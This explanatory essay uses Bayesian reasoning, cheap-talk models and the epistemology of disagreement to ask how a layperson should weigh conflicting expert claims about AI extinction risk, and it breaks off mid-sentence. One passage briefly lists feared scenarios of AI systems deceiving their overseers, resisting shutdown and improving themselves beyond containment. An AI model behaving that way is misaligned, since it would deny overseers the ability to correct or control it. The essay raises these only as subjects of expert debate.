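# How to update on expert claims about a transformative technology that nobody yet understands

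## The question and the concepts it needs

Updating on an expert's claim means changing how likely one thinks something is because an expert has said it. People do this every day with doctors, mechanics and weather forecasters, and it mostly works, partly because they soon find out whether the expert was right. It is much harder with a transformative technology, one that people expect to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The effects lie years ahead, few outsiders can follow the technical arguments, and the experts disagree. Philosophers, statisticians, psychologists and policy analysts have worked on parts of the problem, and artificial intelligence (AI) has recently made it a problem for anyone who follows the news.

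In the autumn of 2026, a newspaper reader finds experts disagreeing about the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The same week, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complains of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. On 1 October, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that Meta's former chief AI scientist is not worried at all. The reader has met none of these people. She cannot run tests inside Anthropic and could not judge the results if she did.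 How much should each statement change her view of the risk?

### Credence, odds and Bayes's rule

A credence is how likely a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. Hubinger's "over 10%" is a report of one. The credence a person holds before a given piece of evidence arrives is her prior, and the one she holds afterwards is her posterior. The link between the two is Bayes's theorem, which Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, gives in this form:

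P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of meeting that evidence at all, which people can seldom estimate. It drops out if one writes the theorem a second time for the possibility that H is false and divides the first line by the second. What remains is the odds form:

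posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her car's timing belt needs replacing, which she had thought 20% likely. The mechanic says this to 90% of customers whose belts are failing, but also to 30% of those whose belts are sound, because the garage earns money on the job. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a credence of about 43%. If she had instead heard it from an inspector who sells nothing, and who also identifies 90% of failing belts but raises a false alarm for only 5% of sound ones, the ratio would have been 18 and her credence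 about 82%. Her credence would have been higher only because the inspector is less likely to say this when the belt is sound.

The test of Einstein's general theory of relativity has the same structure. The theory entailed that the Sun bends light. Physicists had thought this improbable, but observers confirmed it during the eclipse of 1919. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, the more surprising the evidence, the more it should raise one's credence in a theory that predicted it. By contrast, if an expert would have made a statement whether or not it was true, the statement has a ratio close to 1 and should change nobody's mind. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, in effect makes this criticism of the recent warnings. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he says that young researchers who resign over AI know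 they will attract attention, and that resigning lets them feel virtuous. If he is right, many of them would sound the alarm whether or not the danger was real. The same question applies to experts who offer reassurance, including LeCun, who has a new company to talk about.

Bayes's rule does not specify the prior. Some Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while others want credences spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. Two careful people can therefore agree that a statement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and still reach very different credences. If one starts at 1% and the other at 20%, they end near 3% and 43% respectively.

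### What an expert has to offer

An expert who issues a warning may offer data, such as test results, or an argument for her conclusion. Anyone with enough time and training can examine these without trusting her. The fact that she believes the conclusion is also evidence, but mainly for people who have not seen what she has seen.

Test results, internal discussions and years of work on the problem presumably helped shape Hubinger's belief, and the newspaper reader has no access to them. If all of that had pointed towards safety, he would have been less likely to speak as he did. His belief is therefore evidence about the quality of evidence she has not seen. The philosopher Richard Feldman summarised the principle as "evidence of evidence is evidence", and *Evidence of Evidence as Higher Order Evidence* (2019) develops it into an account of how one person should learn from another's state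 of knowledge. Philosophers call a statement testimony when a listener treats it as evidence that it is true.

Testimony therefore provides little information when the speaker has no evidence that the listener hasn't seen. Marcus applies this to Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic started the September argument. Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could testify to what people there think, but Marcus argues that some of his other claims lay outside his expertise. Testimony can also lead readers to count the same evidence twice. Once they have checked the data and worked through the argument, the expert's belief should add only what those do not already cover, such as the chance that the expert knows more than she published or spotted a flaw they missed.

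Newspapers mostly carry expert rhetoric, which means experts' public statements, including their tone, framing and stated probabilities, as distinct from the data and arguments behind them. A reader can respond with deference, which means adopting an expert's credence in place of her own. She can't defer to both Hubinger and LeCun at once, because they disagree, but she can treat each man's statement as evidence and arrive at a credence that neither of them holds.

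### Deep uncertainty

Hubinger's 10% has a different origin from an insurance company's 10%. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can form such a group, because the case is "in a high degree unique". According to Axios, a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. Used this way, the figure expresses uncertainty in Knight's sense, although it is written like a risk.

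Knight observed that even in such cases, a person who faces one isolated decision expresses her opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and then feels towards it as she would towards any other probability. So people can still have credences without statistics, but those credences are less stable. An insurer who has calculated a figure of 10% from thousands of policies will hardly change it when one more house burns down, whereas a 10% that reflects ignorance about a new machine could reasonably become 2% or 40% after one good experiment.

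Later analysts widened the category. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND report, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the different outcomes. Ignorance or disagreement about any one of these is enough. The newspaper reader therefore faces deep uncertainty when the experts she hears give conflicting numbers, even if each expert is quite sure. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, distinguish two degrees of the condition. In the milder one, people can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. In the more severe one, they know only that they do not know what the future could hold.

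New technologies tend to produce deep uncertainty, most obviously because they have no past cases of their own. Anyone who wants a base rate has to take it from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the rate for a new one. The choice of class can determine the answer, as the blogger Scott Alexander shows in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. If AI belongs with the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, the base rate for extinction is about 0%. If it belongs with the dozen or so occasions on which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, the rate is about 100%. Neither class is obviously the right one, and choosing between them requires an argument that doesn't rest on the base rates.

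Slow feedback adds to the problem by weakening the usual grounds for trusting a forecaster. A weather forecaster learns every day how accurate she was, but nobody can score a claim about the next decade until the decade is over, and nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of human extinction. A domain expert, someone with specialist knowledge of the subject of a forecast, may understand the technology thoroughly but have no record of long-range predictions about it. A superforecaster is a generalist whose past forecasts on short-range questions were among the most accurate in a tournament. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to questions about the next ten or thirty years.

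Specialists also disagree about their models of how AI could cause harm. Some worry that people will use it to design biological weapons. Others worry about systems that deceive their overseers and resist being shut down, or about AI that improves AI faster than anyone can contain. Someone can find the weapons scenario plausible and the runaway improvement absurd. Jordan objects at an earlier step, because he regards "superintelligence" as a term from science fiction. A dispute like this may have a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Whether engineers can reliably control a system more capable than themselves is a crux for many people, though perhaps not for Jordan, who doubts that the description refers to anything real.

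More research may not narrow the gap. Walker and colleagues point out that new knowledge about a complex process can increase uncertainty by revealing how much people had overlooked. Lempert and colleagues add a difficulty peculiar to the long term, which is that future people will shape it by their own decisions. If a warning leads a government to act and the disaster does not happen, an observer may be unable to tell whether the warning was wrong or effective.

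### What epistemic humility requires

Epistemic humility means being no more confident, for or against a claim, than one's evidence and one's ability to judge it warrant. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye imagines a detective who correctly identifies a murderer from fingerprints and witnesses, then remembers that he has not slept for days. The evidence is the same, but he now has a reason to wonder whether he read it properly. A layperson weighing technical arguments about AI is in a similar position because they lack training.

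According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, if an equally informed and thoughtful person reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence, that is arguably a reason to suspect an error in one's own reasoning. This applies to experts too, so to the extent that Hubinger and LeCun are equally informed, their disagreement gives each of them such a reason. How sure they feel does not help much because, as Knight remarked, people's confidence in their own judgments is largely independent of the quality of those judgments.

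Many people infer from this that a humble person should assign a low probability to catastrophe. Alexander calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the inference that because nobody has any idea how things will go, they will go well. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the results of radical technological change and that society should go ahead with it. Cowen is right that destruction is easier to describe than the slow ways in which a society adapts, so a person who reasons about the future for long enough may talk herself into gloom. But that is a reason to give less weight to elaborate stories, including hopeful ones, and it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. Alexander compares the case to an alien starship on its way to Earth, where complete ignorance of the aliens' intentions would not be reassuring.

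Alexander's own remedy is less convincing. He holds that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should assign it 50%. But a new technology might kill everyone, make everyone rich, or do neither. Someone who knew nothing about these outcomes would have to give each 50%, for a total of 150%, which breaks the laws of probability. The figure depends on how one divides up the future. Alexander himself makes this objection to people who list a hundred scenarios and conclude that extinction, as one of them, has a 1% chance. In practice he does not use 50% either, but gives extinction from AI a 33% chance after thinking about it. It is fair of him to demand that anyone with a different number argue for it.

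Declining to give a probability doesn't help, because a phrase like Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, so nobody can test it or disagree with it. A humble person can still give a credence, say how unstable it is, and name the evidence that would change it.

These requirements apply as much to people who dismiss the danger as to people alarmed by it. Moving from even odds to a 99.9% credence in disaster takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a thousand, and moving to 0.1% takes equally strong evidence against disaster. A sceptic may reply that she never started from even odds. She may well be right, but then she needs an argument for her prior. A credence of exactly zero is worse, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could change it.

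### Belief and action

LeCun's phrase "zero concerns" could mean that he thinks extinction is practically impossible, or that he sees a small chance of it but considers it not worth worrying about, so the phrase is not quite a credence. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) describes the same ambiguity in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. When colleagues dismiss AI risk, he often cannot tell whether they are confident that the risk is negligible or think that people should ignore it even though it is not. He finds both positions unreasonable. They still call for different replies, because the first is a claim about the technology and the second is about what to do.

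What a person should do depends on what she cares about as well as what she believes. In the simplest textbook case, someone with a 30% credence in rain should be willing to pay up to $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone with the same credence may rightly refuse the bet if she hates the anxiety of betting.

The gap widens when the stakes are larger. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A passenger who heard that figure would leave the plane without asking whether it came from statistics or an engineer's hunch, because she would lose only a few hours waiting for another flight. Whether the same 10% justifies halting a technology depends on what people would lose by stopping, whether the halt would hold, and who would carry on regardless. Because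 the figure includes none of this, two people who share it can want opposite policies. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may also support a cheap inspection alongside someone who puts it at 20%.

Some analysts would start with the decision to be made. Lempert and colleagues propose asking which actions today are consistent with long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that experts who offer policymakers predictions under these conditions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The newspaper reader could then support a policy that does tolerably well whether Hubinger or LeCun is right, without first deciding whom to believe. She would still need rough credences, since someone has to judge which futures are plausible enough to plan for.

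Knight thought that an intelligent person hardly ever treats a decision as completely isolated, because life brings many decisions and a gain from one can make up for a loss from another. He made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. An existential catastrophe would be such a case for everyone at once, and rules for acting before anyone has proved a danger have to account for that.

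## How much a single expert's statement should move you

An engineer says that the dam above a town has a dangerous fault. A resident who had thought this 1% likely cannot inspect the dam. As with the mechanic, she needs the likelihood ratio of the warning. This is easier to estimate in two parts: how well the engineer's belief tracks the truth, and how well the engineer's statement tracks that belief.

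### Competence and sincerity

Suppose the engineer comes to believe a dam is faulty in 70% of cases where it is and 10% of cases where it isn't. When she believes a dam is faulty, she says so 80% of the time, and she never says so otherwise. The chance of hearing her warning is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 if the dam is faulty and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if it is sound. The likelihood ratio is 7, so the resident's odds go from 1:99 to 7:99, a credence of about 6.6%.

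The figure is low even though the engineer is competent and honest, and counting dams shows why. Out of 10,000 dams, 100 are faulty, and she warns about 56 of them. She also warns about 792 of the 9,900 sound ones. So only 56 of her 848 warnings are correct.

Now suppose that she also gives the warning 10% of the time when she does not believe it, perhaps because her firm sells repairs. The chance of a warning becomes 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59 if the dam has a fault and 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 if it is sound. The ratio falls to about 3.5 and the resident's credence to about 3.4%. This small amount of insincerity halves the ratio because the engineer correctly sees no fault in nine out of ten sound dams, so she has many opportunities to give a warning she does not believe. Such warnings now make up more than half of those she gives about sound dams.

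In general, let t be the chance that the expert believes the claim if it is true, and f the chance that she believes it if it is false. Let s be the chance that she says it when she believes it, and u the chance that she says it when she doesn't. Then:

likelihood ratio = [t × s + (1 − t) × u] / [f × s + (1 − f) × u]

If u is zero, s cancels and the ratio is t divided by f. So an engineer who voices only one worry in ten is as informative, when she does speak, as one who voices them all, provided neither ever invents a worry. If u equals s, she is as likely to voice a worry she doesn't have as one she does, so the ratio is 1 and her statement is no evidence either way, however well she understands dams.

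As long as the engineer is more likely to make the claim when she believes it than when she doesn't, the ratio can't exceed t divided by f, which depends on her competence. People often argue about whether an expert really means a warning, but even if the resident learns that this engineer always means hers, the resident should raise her estimate only to 6.6%. Reaching even odds would take a ratio of 99, which an engineer who detects 70% of faults could provide only if she wrongly suspected no more than about one sound dam in 140.

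Belief comes in degrees. The engineer's near-certainty may be stronger evidence than a mild suspicion if she becomes nearly certain only when she has seen a crack. The resident should then use the values of t and f for near-certainty. But some people are nearly certain about everything, and for them the ratio hardly changes.

No AI researcher has a track record of judging many transformative technologies, so any values of t and f for her are guesses. Estimating them separately still helps. Someone who was convinced as a teenager that AI would destroy the world, and chose her career for that reason, might well believe it today even if AI were safe. Her f is then close to her t, so her belief is weak evidence on this question, even if she is sincere and knows a great deal about AI.

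### What interests do to a message

The engineer whose firm sells repairs is in what Guerrero calls a "strategic expertise context" (*Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*). The expert knows far more than the listener, both know this, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for distrust. Patients, voters and car owners are often in this position. Expertise makes the expert more likely to be right, but it also makes implausible claims harder for the listener to notice.

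Guerrero treats expertise and sincerity as separate questions, which correspond to the two parts of the ratio. Degrees and licences help establish expertise but do little to establish sincerity. He describes an extreme case in which a company pays an expert to make a claim, the money is her only reason for making it, and the company would want people to believe it whether or not it was true. The listener should then discount the statement entirely, which corresponds to u = s in the formula.

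Most cases are less clear, and disclosing interests is of limited help, because almost every expert has something to disclose if one counts prestige, influence and the wish to be heard. Disclosure also often reveals little new, just as customers already know that a mechanic profits from repairs. Guerrero regards it as necessary but far from sufficient, and would also look at the expert's record of integrity, including whether she has hidden results that went against her or kept repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. An outsider can sometimes find this out without understanding the subject.

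He concludes that a bare statement in such a context does not give the listener knowledge, because she could too easily have believed something false. He may be right about knowledge, but a resident who moves from 1% to 3.4% does not claim to know anything, and the move is still justified.

Economists have worked out how much a message can convey when the sender's and listener's interests differ. They call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot verify it. The classic analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In a version of its main example, the danger from a dam is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the engineer knows the value. The owner wants repair spending to match the danger, while the engineer always wants him to spend 0.1 more. For each of them, the loss is the square of the gap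 between actual spending and their preferred amount.

If the owner took the engineer's figures at face value, she would add 0.1 to each. He would anticipate this and subtract 0.1, so she would add more, and precise figures would soon mean nothing. Coarse messages can still be informative, and the most informative stable arrangement has two of them, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The owner responds by spending 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the engineer would like him to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. She prefers the lower amount when the danger is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted him to overspend by 0.25 or more, she could not credibly tell him anything.

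The message "below 0.3" is more informative than "above 0.3" because it rules out most of the scale. Similarly, an engineer who always wants more repairs tells you the most when she says that few are needed.

An expert's statement is stronger evidence when it goes against her interest. Take an engineer with the same competence as before who works for the dam's owner. She judges 90% of sound dams and 30% of unsound dams to be sound, so if she were always sincere, her reassurance would have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of soundness. Suppose that pressure from the owner leads her to say "sound" 90% of the time when she believes it and 60% of the time when she doesn't. The ratio drops to about 1.3. If she warns of a fault instead, the warning keeps nearly its full ratio of 7 in favour of a fault, because she has no reason to make one up. Applying this to AI requires knowing which statements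 go against a company's interest, and some critics argue that even warnings of extinction are good marketing.

A speaker can also choose a message that takes effort or sacrifice to send. Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who cannot see which applicants are productive. If studying is easier for productive people, a degree can identify them even if it teaches them nothing, because the others would not find it worth the effort. A demanding signal is informative only if sending it is easier, or more rewarding, for people who have the quality in question than for people who are faking it.

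An engineer who moves her family out of the valley below the dam passes this test, since the move is worth the trouble only to someone who fears a flood. Guerrero gives an example of behaviour that suggests safety, in which officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines for the year 2000 computer problem were flying on one of its aircraft as the new year began. A researcher who resigns from an AI company also makes a sacrifice if she gives up shares, but her resignation is a weaker signal if, as Jordan suggests, the attention she receives makes up for the loss.

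However much the engineer gives up to send the signal, it is mainly evidence that she is sincere. It reduces u, so it can bring her ratio back up towards 7, but it can't correct a mistaken calculation about the dam. It may also show how confident she is that the fault exists, which matters if her strong beliefs are more accurate than her weak ones.

### Who gets heard, and who stays silent

So far the resident has heard from one engineer, who happened to inspect her dam. A newspaper reader mostly hears from people journalists chose for what they had to say, and that selection can make a statement worthless as evidence even when the speaker is competent and sincere.

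Suppose that 100 engineers inspect the dam independently, all as good as the first and always sincere. If the dam is sound, each has an 8% chance of warning of a fault, so the chance that at least one does is over 99.9%. If the dam is faulty, at least one warning is also practically certain. A resident who hears only that "an engineer has warned of a fault" has therefore learned almost nothing. The ratio of 7 applied to an engineer she had picked before knowing what the engineer would say.

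The same problem arises with larger numbers. A field might have 5,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 would be alarmed if a danger were real and 100 if it were not. A reporter who wants to quote twenty alarmed researchers can find them in either case, so the quotes should barely change the reader's view. If the reporter drew twenty names at random and found four of them alarmed, that result would be nearly 390 times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. These numbers are invented, and a real reader would not know them, but four alarmed researchers in a random sample of twenty can be much stronger evidence than twenty whom a reporter chose because they were alarmed.

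The reader needs to estimate how many alarmed people the field would contain if the claim were false, and whether she would have heard from them. If there would be only five, and she probably wouldn't have heard from them, then twenty warnings are strong evidence. In AI there would surely be more than twenty, since the field is large and people in it disagree about almost everything, so twenty warnings are much weaker evidence. The same goes for twenty reassuring experts. The arguments and test results that these experts present are still as good as they would be coming from anyone else.

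Silence can also be evidence. Suppose the first engineer inspects the dam and says nothing. If she is never insincere, this happens at 44% of faulty dams and 92% of sound ones, a ratio of 0.48, so the resident's credence that the dam is faulty should fall from 1% to about 0.5%. But if a contract with the owner leads her to voice only one worry in ten, she stays silent at 93% of faulty dams and 99% of sound ones, and the resident's credence should barely change. Silence is informative when the expert has looked into the question, would probably have spoken if worried, and would have been heard by the listener. The silence of an AI researcher who has never studied the risks, or whose employer restricts what she may say, is poor evidence of safety.

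A whole field may also change what it says without its members changing their minds. Woodard (2025) points out in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing* that when a view gains ground, its supporters may become more vocal while dissenters go quiet. She suggests that the recent surge of public opposition to diversity programmes in the United States came partly from people who had doubted the programmes all along and now risked less by saying so. A sudden shift towards alarm or calm among AI researchers could have the same explanation.

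### What to do with a stated probability

Hubinger put the odds that AI will cause human extinction at over 10%. It is not obvious whether a listener should treat such a figure as evidence for extinction or against it.

A reader could average their own credence with the expert's, moving from 1% to 5.5% on hearing "10%". This is simple, but it can go wrong even when two people nearly agree. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% sure. Averaging would make her slightly less confident, but she should become more confident, because the two of them are very unlikely to have made the same mistake.

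Strictly, the doctor should apply Bayes's theorem to the fact that her colleague said "96%". To do that, she needs to know how probable each possible answer was if the dosage was right and if it was wrong, and people seldom know this about a colleague, let alone a stranger. Easwaran and colleagues propose a shortcut. They assume that the chance of the other person reporting a credence q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false. The likelihood ratio of the report is then q / (1 − q), which is the other person's odds, so the listener multiplies her own odds by them. The doctor multiplies about 32 by 24 and ends up just over 99.8% sure.

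With this shortcut, a report of 50% changes nothing, a higher one raises the reader's estimate, and a lower one reduces it. If a reader thinks extinction is 1% likely and an expert says 10%, she would have to multiply her odds by one ninth. The expert's warning would lower her estimate to about 0.11%.

Easwaran and colleagues expect the simple version to fail in such cases, and they allow the listener to move the neutral point, which is the report that would leave her credence unchanged. They give the example of friends in Southern California planning a day at the beach. All of them know that it is sunny there about 80% of the time, so a friend who says "80%" has added nothing, and one who says "70%" has given the others a reason to expect clouds. The neutral point also moves if the speaker has a known leaning, as a basketball fan does when he estimates his own team's chances. If the neutral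 point is n, the likelihood ratio becomes:

[q / (1 − q)] ÷ [n / (1 − n)]

For a reader who starts at 1% and hears "10%", the result depends heavily on n.

| Neutral report | Likelihood ratio of "10%" | Reader's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.11% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.45% |
| 10% | 1 | 1% |
| 5% | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 11 | 10% |

The last row is full deference, since the reader ends up with the expert's credence. Easwaran and colleagues show when this is right. Suppose two people pool what they know and agree on a figure, and then only one of them gathers more evidence. When that person returns with a new figure, the other should adopt it. A newspaper reader and an AI researcher have never agreed on a figure, so the reader has to guess what the researcher would have said if everything he saw inside the company had been unremarkable. If the researcher says 10%, and people who choose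 to work on AI safety tend to start at around 10%, his figure should not move the reader, but if he would otherwise have said 1%, it should move the reader a long way.

The simple rule treats an even split as neutral, so the neutral point depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Alexander's 50% has the same problem, and Easwaran and colleagues do not claim to solve it.

The shortcut can also count shared evidence twice. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that, for opinions about an objective chance, the multiplying rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Suppose two people start with no idea how a coin is biased, then one sees 7 heads in 10 tosses and the other sees 6 heads in 10 different tosses. If they exchange their full opinions about the bias and multiply, each reaches the opinion they would have formed after seeing 13 heads in 20 tosses.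 If both had watched the same 10 tosses, multiplying would count every toss twice. A reader who has studied the same published papers as the expert should therefore set the neutral point at the figure those papers support.

### When an expert changes her mind

An expert's opinion is easier to interpret if you know what she used to think. Woodard imagines two philosophers, Alex and Brisa, who disagree about whether pragmatism is fruitful. In one version, they have always disagreed. In the other, Alex rejected pragmatism for the reasons Brisa gives now, but changed his mind. Most people feel that Brisa should be more troubled in the second version, although Alex holds the same view in both and has offered no new argument for it.

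According to Woodard, this is because Alex has probably spent more time on the question than Brisa, and he cannot simply have missed the reasons that persuade her, since they once persuaded him. This gives her some reason to doubt her own judgment. It also suggests that there are considerations she has not seen and should look for. Woodard thinks the right response is usually to reopen the question rather than adopt the convert's view straight away.

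The multiplying rule can put numbers on this. An expert who has always given a claim 50% may have seen no evidence that bears on it, but one who has moved from 5% to 50% has gone from odds of 1:19 to even odds, so by her own judgment she has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. The reader can use her old credence as the neutral point instead of having to guess it. The reader should still not multiply their own odds by 19, because the expert may have misjudged the evidence and the reader may already have some of it.

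All of this assumes that the change was real and that evidence caused it. Woodard mentions nominees at the 2025 US Senate confirmation hearings who abruptly reversed their positions, apparently to win votes. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, declared his support for the polio vaccine. Sincere converts can be unreliable too, because people who change their minds for social or emotional reasons often invent good reasons afterwards. The change is also not real if the person never had a settled view.

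Since outsiders can't see an expert's motives for changing their mind, Woodard suggests looking at what the expert gained or lost by it. A change of mind is weaker evidence if the expert benefits from it, and stronger if the expert loses by it. Woodard admits that this test can mislead, because people who join cults often give up a great deal and get something in return that outsiders don't see. She also gives more weight to a change of mind when it concerns the expert's own field, when the expert has not switched back and forth, and when several experts changed their minds independently.

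Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, sets stricter conditions for experts who change their minds. Such an expert should still accept the same standards of evidence and basic concepts as the rest of the field. She should appear to have changed her mind because of evidence, with no bias that would explain the change better. Her new view should also lead to successful new predictions.

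Bennington's model case is Georg Rheticus, a mathematician whose teacher held that the Sun goes round the Earth. Rheticus travelled to Poland in 1539 to find out whether Copernicus's new system had any merit, and within four months he was a complete convert. He then explained his reasons at length to his old teacher. C. C. Little is the opposite case. He wrote in a 1944 booklet for the American Cancer Society that it was unwise to fill one's lungs repeatedly with tobacco smoke. He later became the first scientific director of the tobacco industry's research committee, and by 1960 he no longer thought it unwise. He also argued in court that living smokers without cancer proved smoking and cancer were unrelated, which is not how other scientists understood causes.

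Both cases are easy to judge now, and Bennington considers the objection that Rheticus looks impressive only because he turned out to be right. Bennington replies that Rheticus's contemporaries, including his old teacher, already respected him and welcomed his work. That makes him a credible witness, but other competent astronomers heard the same arguments and remained unconvinced for at least two generations. The condition of successful predictions would have settled the matter, but someone who had to decide in 1540 could not have waited for them, and someone who hears of a recent conversion usually can't either. The other conditions can be hard to interpret. Bennington gives the example of the astronomer Avi Loeb, who has argued that an alien craft may have visited the solar system. Loeb's willingness to endure his colleagues' criticism might mean that he has good evidence, or that he enjoys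 the attention.

### Geoffrey Hinton in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for that work. In May 2023 he announced he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or longer away, and that he no longer thought so. Soon afterwards he suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

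He does well on most of the tests. He had previously held a definite view, and the question of how well machines can learn is central to his field. He gave reasons that other researchers could assess, above all that identical copies of a digital system can each learn something different and share it at once, which human brains cannot do. He also gave up a position at Google and said that part of him regretted his life's work. It is hard to find a benefit that would explain his change of view as well as Little's new job explains Little's.

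There are still good reasons to discount Hinton's statement. He gave up less by making it than it seems, because he was 75, his reputation was secure, and the announcement brought him a great deal of attention. There is also a selection effect. In a field of thousands, some eminent researcher was likely to become alarmed whether or not the danger was real, and one who had become calmer would not have made the front page. This second objection is weaker for Hinton than for most experts, because very few people had his standing and a reader could have named him in advance as someone whose opinion she would want.

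His record of predictions is mixed. He was right about neural networks when most of his colleagues had given up on them. But in 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. His new forecast is also that AI will advance quickly, so the earlier mistake bears directly on it.

The change of mind Hinton described to the *Times* was about when machines would overtake people, and that is the most important limit on how much it should move a reader. Whether machines would then escape control, and whether governments would react in time, depends on politics, economics, and engineering that does not yet exist. Hinton's work on learning algorithms gives him much less of an advantage on those questions. A reader can reasonably give his view a good deal of weight on the timing and only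 a little on what would follow.

Suppose he went from 10% to 50% on the claim that machines will surpass people within twenty years, which means he gave the evidence a likelihood ratio of 9. But much of what impressed him was the performance of chatbots that anyone could use by then, and he had published his argument about digital copies. A ratio of 2 or 3 seems more reasonable for a reader who had already taken both into account, and it would move her from 10% to between 18% and 25%. By the autumn of 2026 she should give his 2023 statement even less weight on timing, because she can look at three years of results that he had not seen.

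## Choosing between experts who disagree

Suppose a second engineer inspects the dam and says it is sound. She is as competent as the first and has no stake in the answer, so her reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of soundness, against the first engineer's 7 in favour of a fault. If the two worked separately, the resident can multiply the prior odds of a fault, 1:99, by 7 and divide by 3, which gives a credence of about 2.3% that the dam has a fault. The calculation is easy only because the example supplies both engineers' error rates. A real resident would have to judge which engineer to trust more while knowing less about dams than either.

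In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/two-expert problem. He asks whether a novice who has no opinions of her own in the field, or doesn't trust the ones she has, can still have good reason to believe one expert over the other.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things the novice might look at: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

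A novice usually can't check an expert's premises or judge how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every point and the other never offers a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Quick or polished replies are weaker evidence, since experts can be coached to give them. A new technology gives the novice one advantage, because many of the premises aren't technical. The argument that AI will escape control, for example, may depend on whether companies would delay a profitable product, and someone who has followed business news for years can judge that about as well as a programmer. But there are few results to refute either side, so both can usually find an answer to every objection.

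Credentials show that examiners were satisfied with someone's grasp of a field's accepted methods and facts. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that a person can build AI systems, but much weaker evidence that she can foresee how those systems will affect society, because there are no accepted methods for doing so that she could be examined on.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating the evidence to attract funding, because a second opinion from the same field will have the same bias. AI companies and organisations that warn about AI both find it easier to raise money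 if people expect AI to become very powerful. A reader who only compares the two won't notice a bias they share.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something about the subject, and a novice can discover this without learning astronomy. She can then place some trust in people whom successful experts have trained or recommended. For a transformative technology, she has to make do with records on related questions, such as how soon a machine would pass a particular test.

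### When agreement adds nothing

That leaves agreement from other experts, which looks like the easiest evidence to use. Suppose the novice knows that expert X believes a claim H, and then learns that Y believes it too. Goldman shows that Y's agreement should multiply her odds by:

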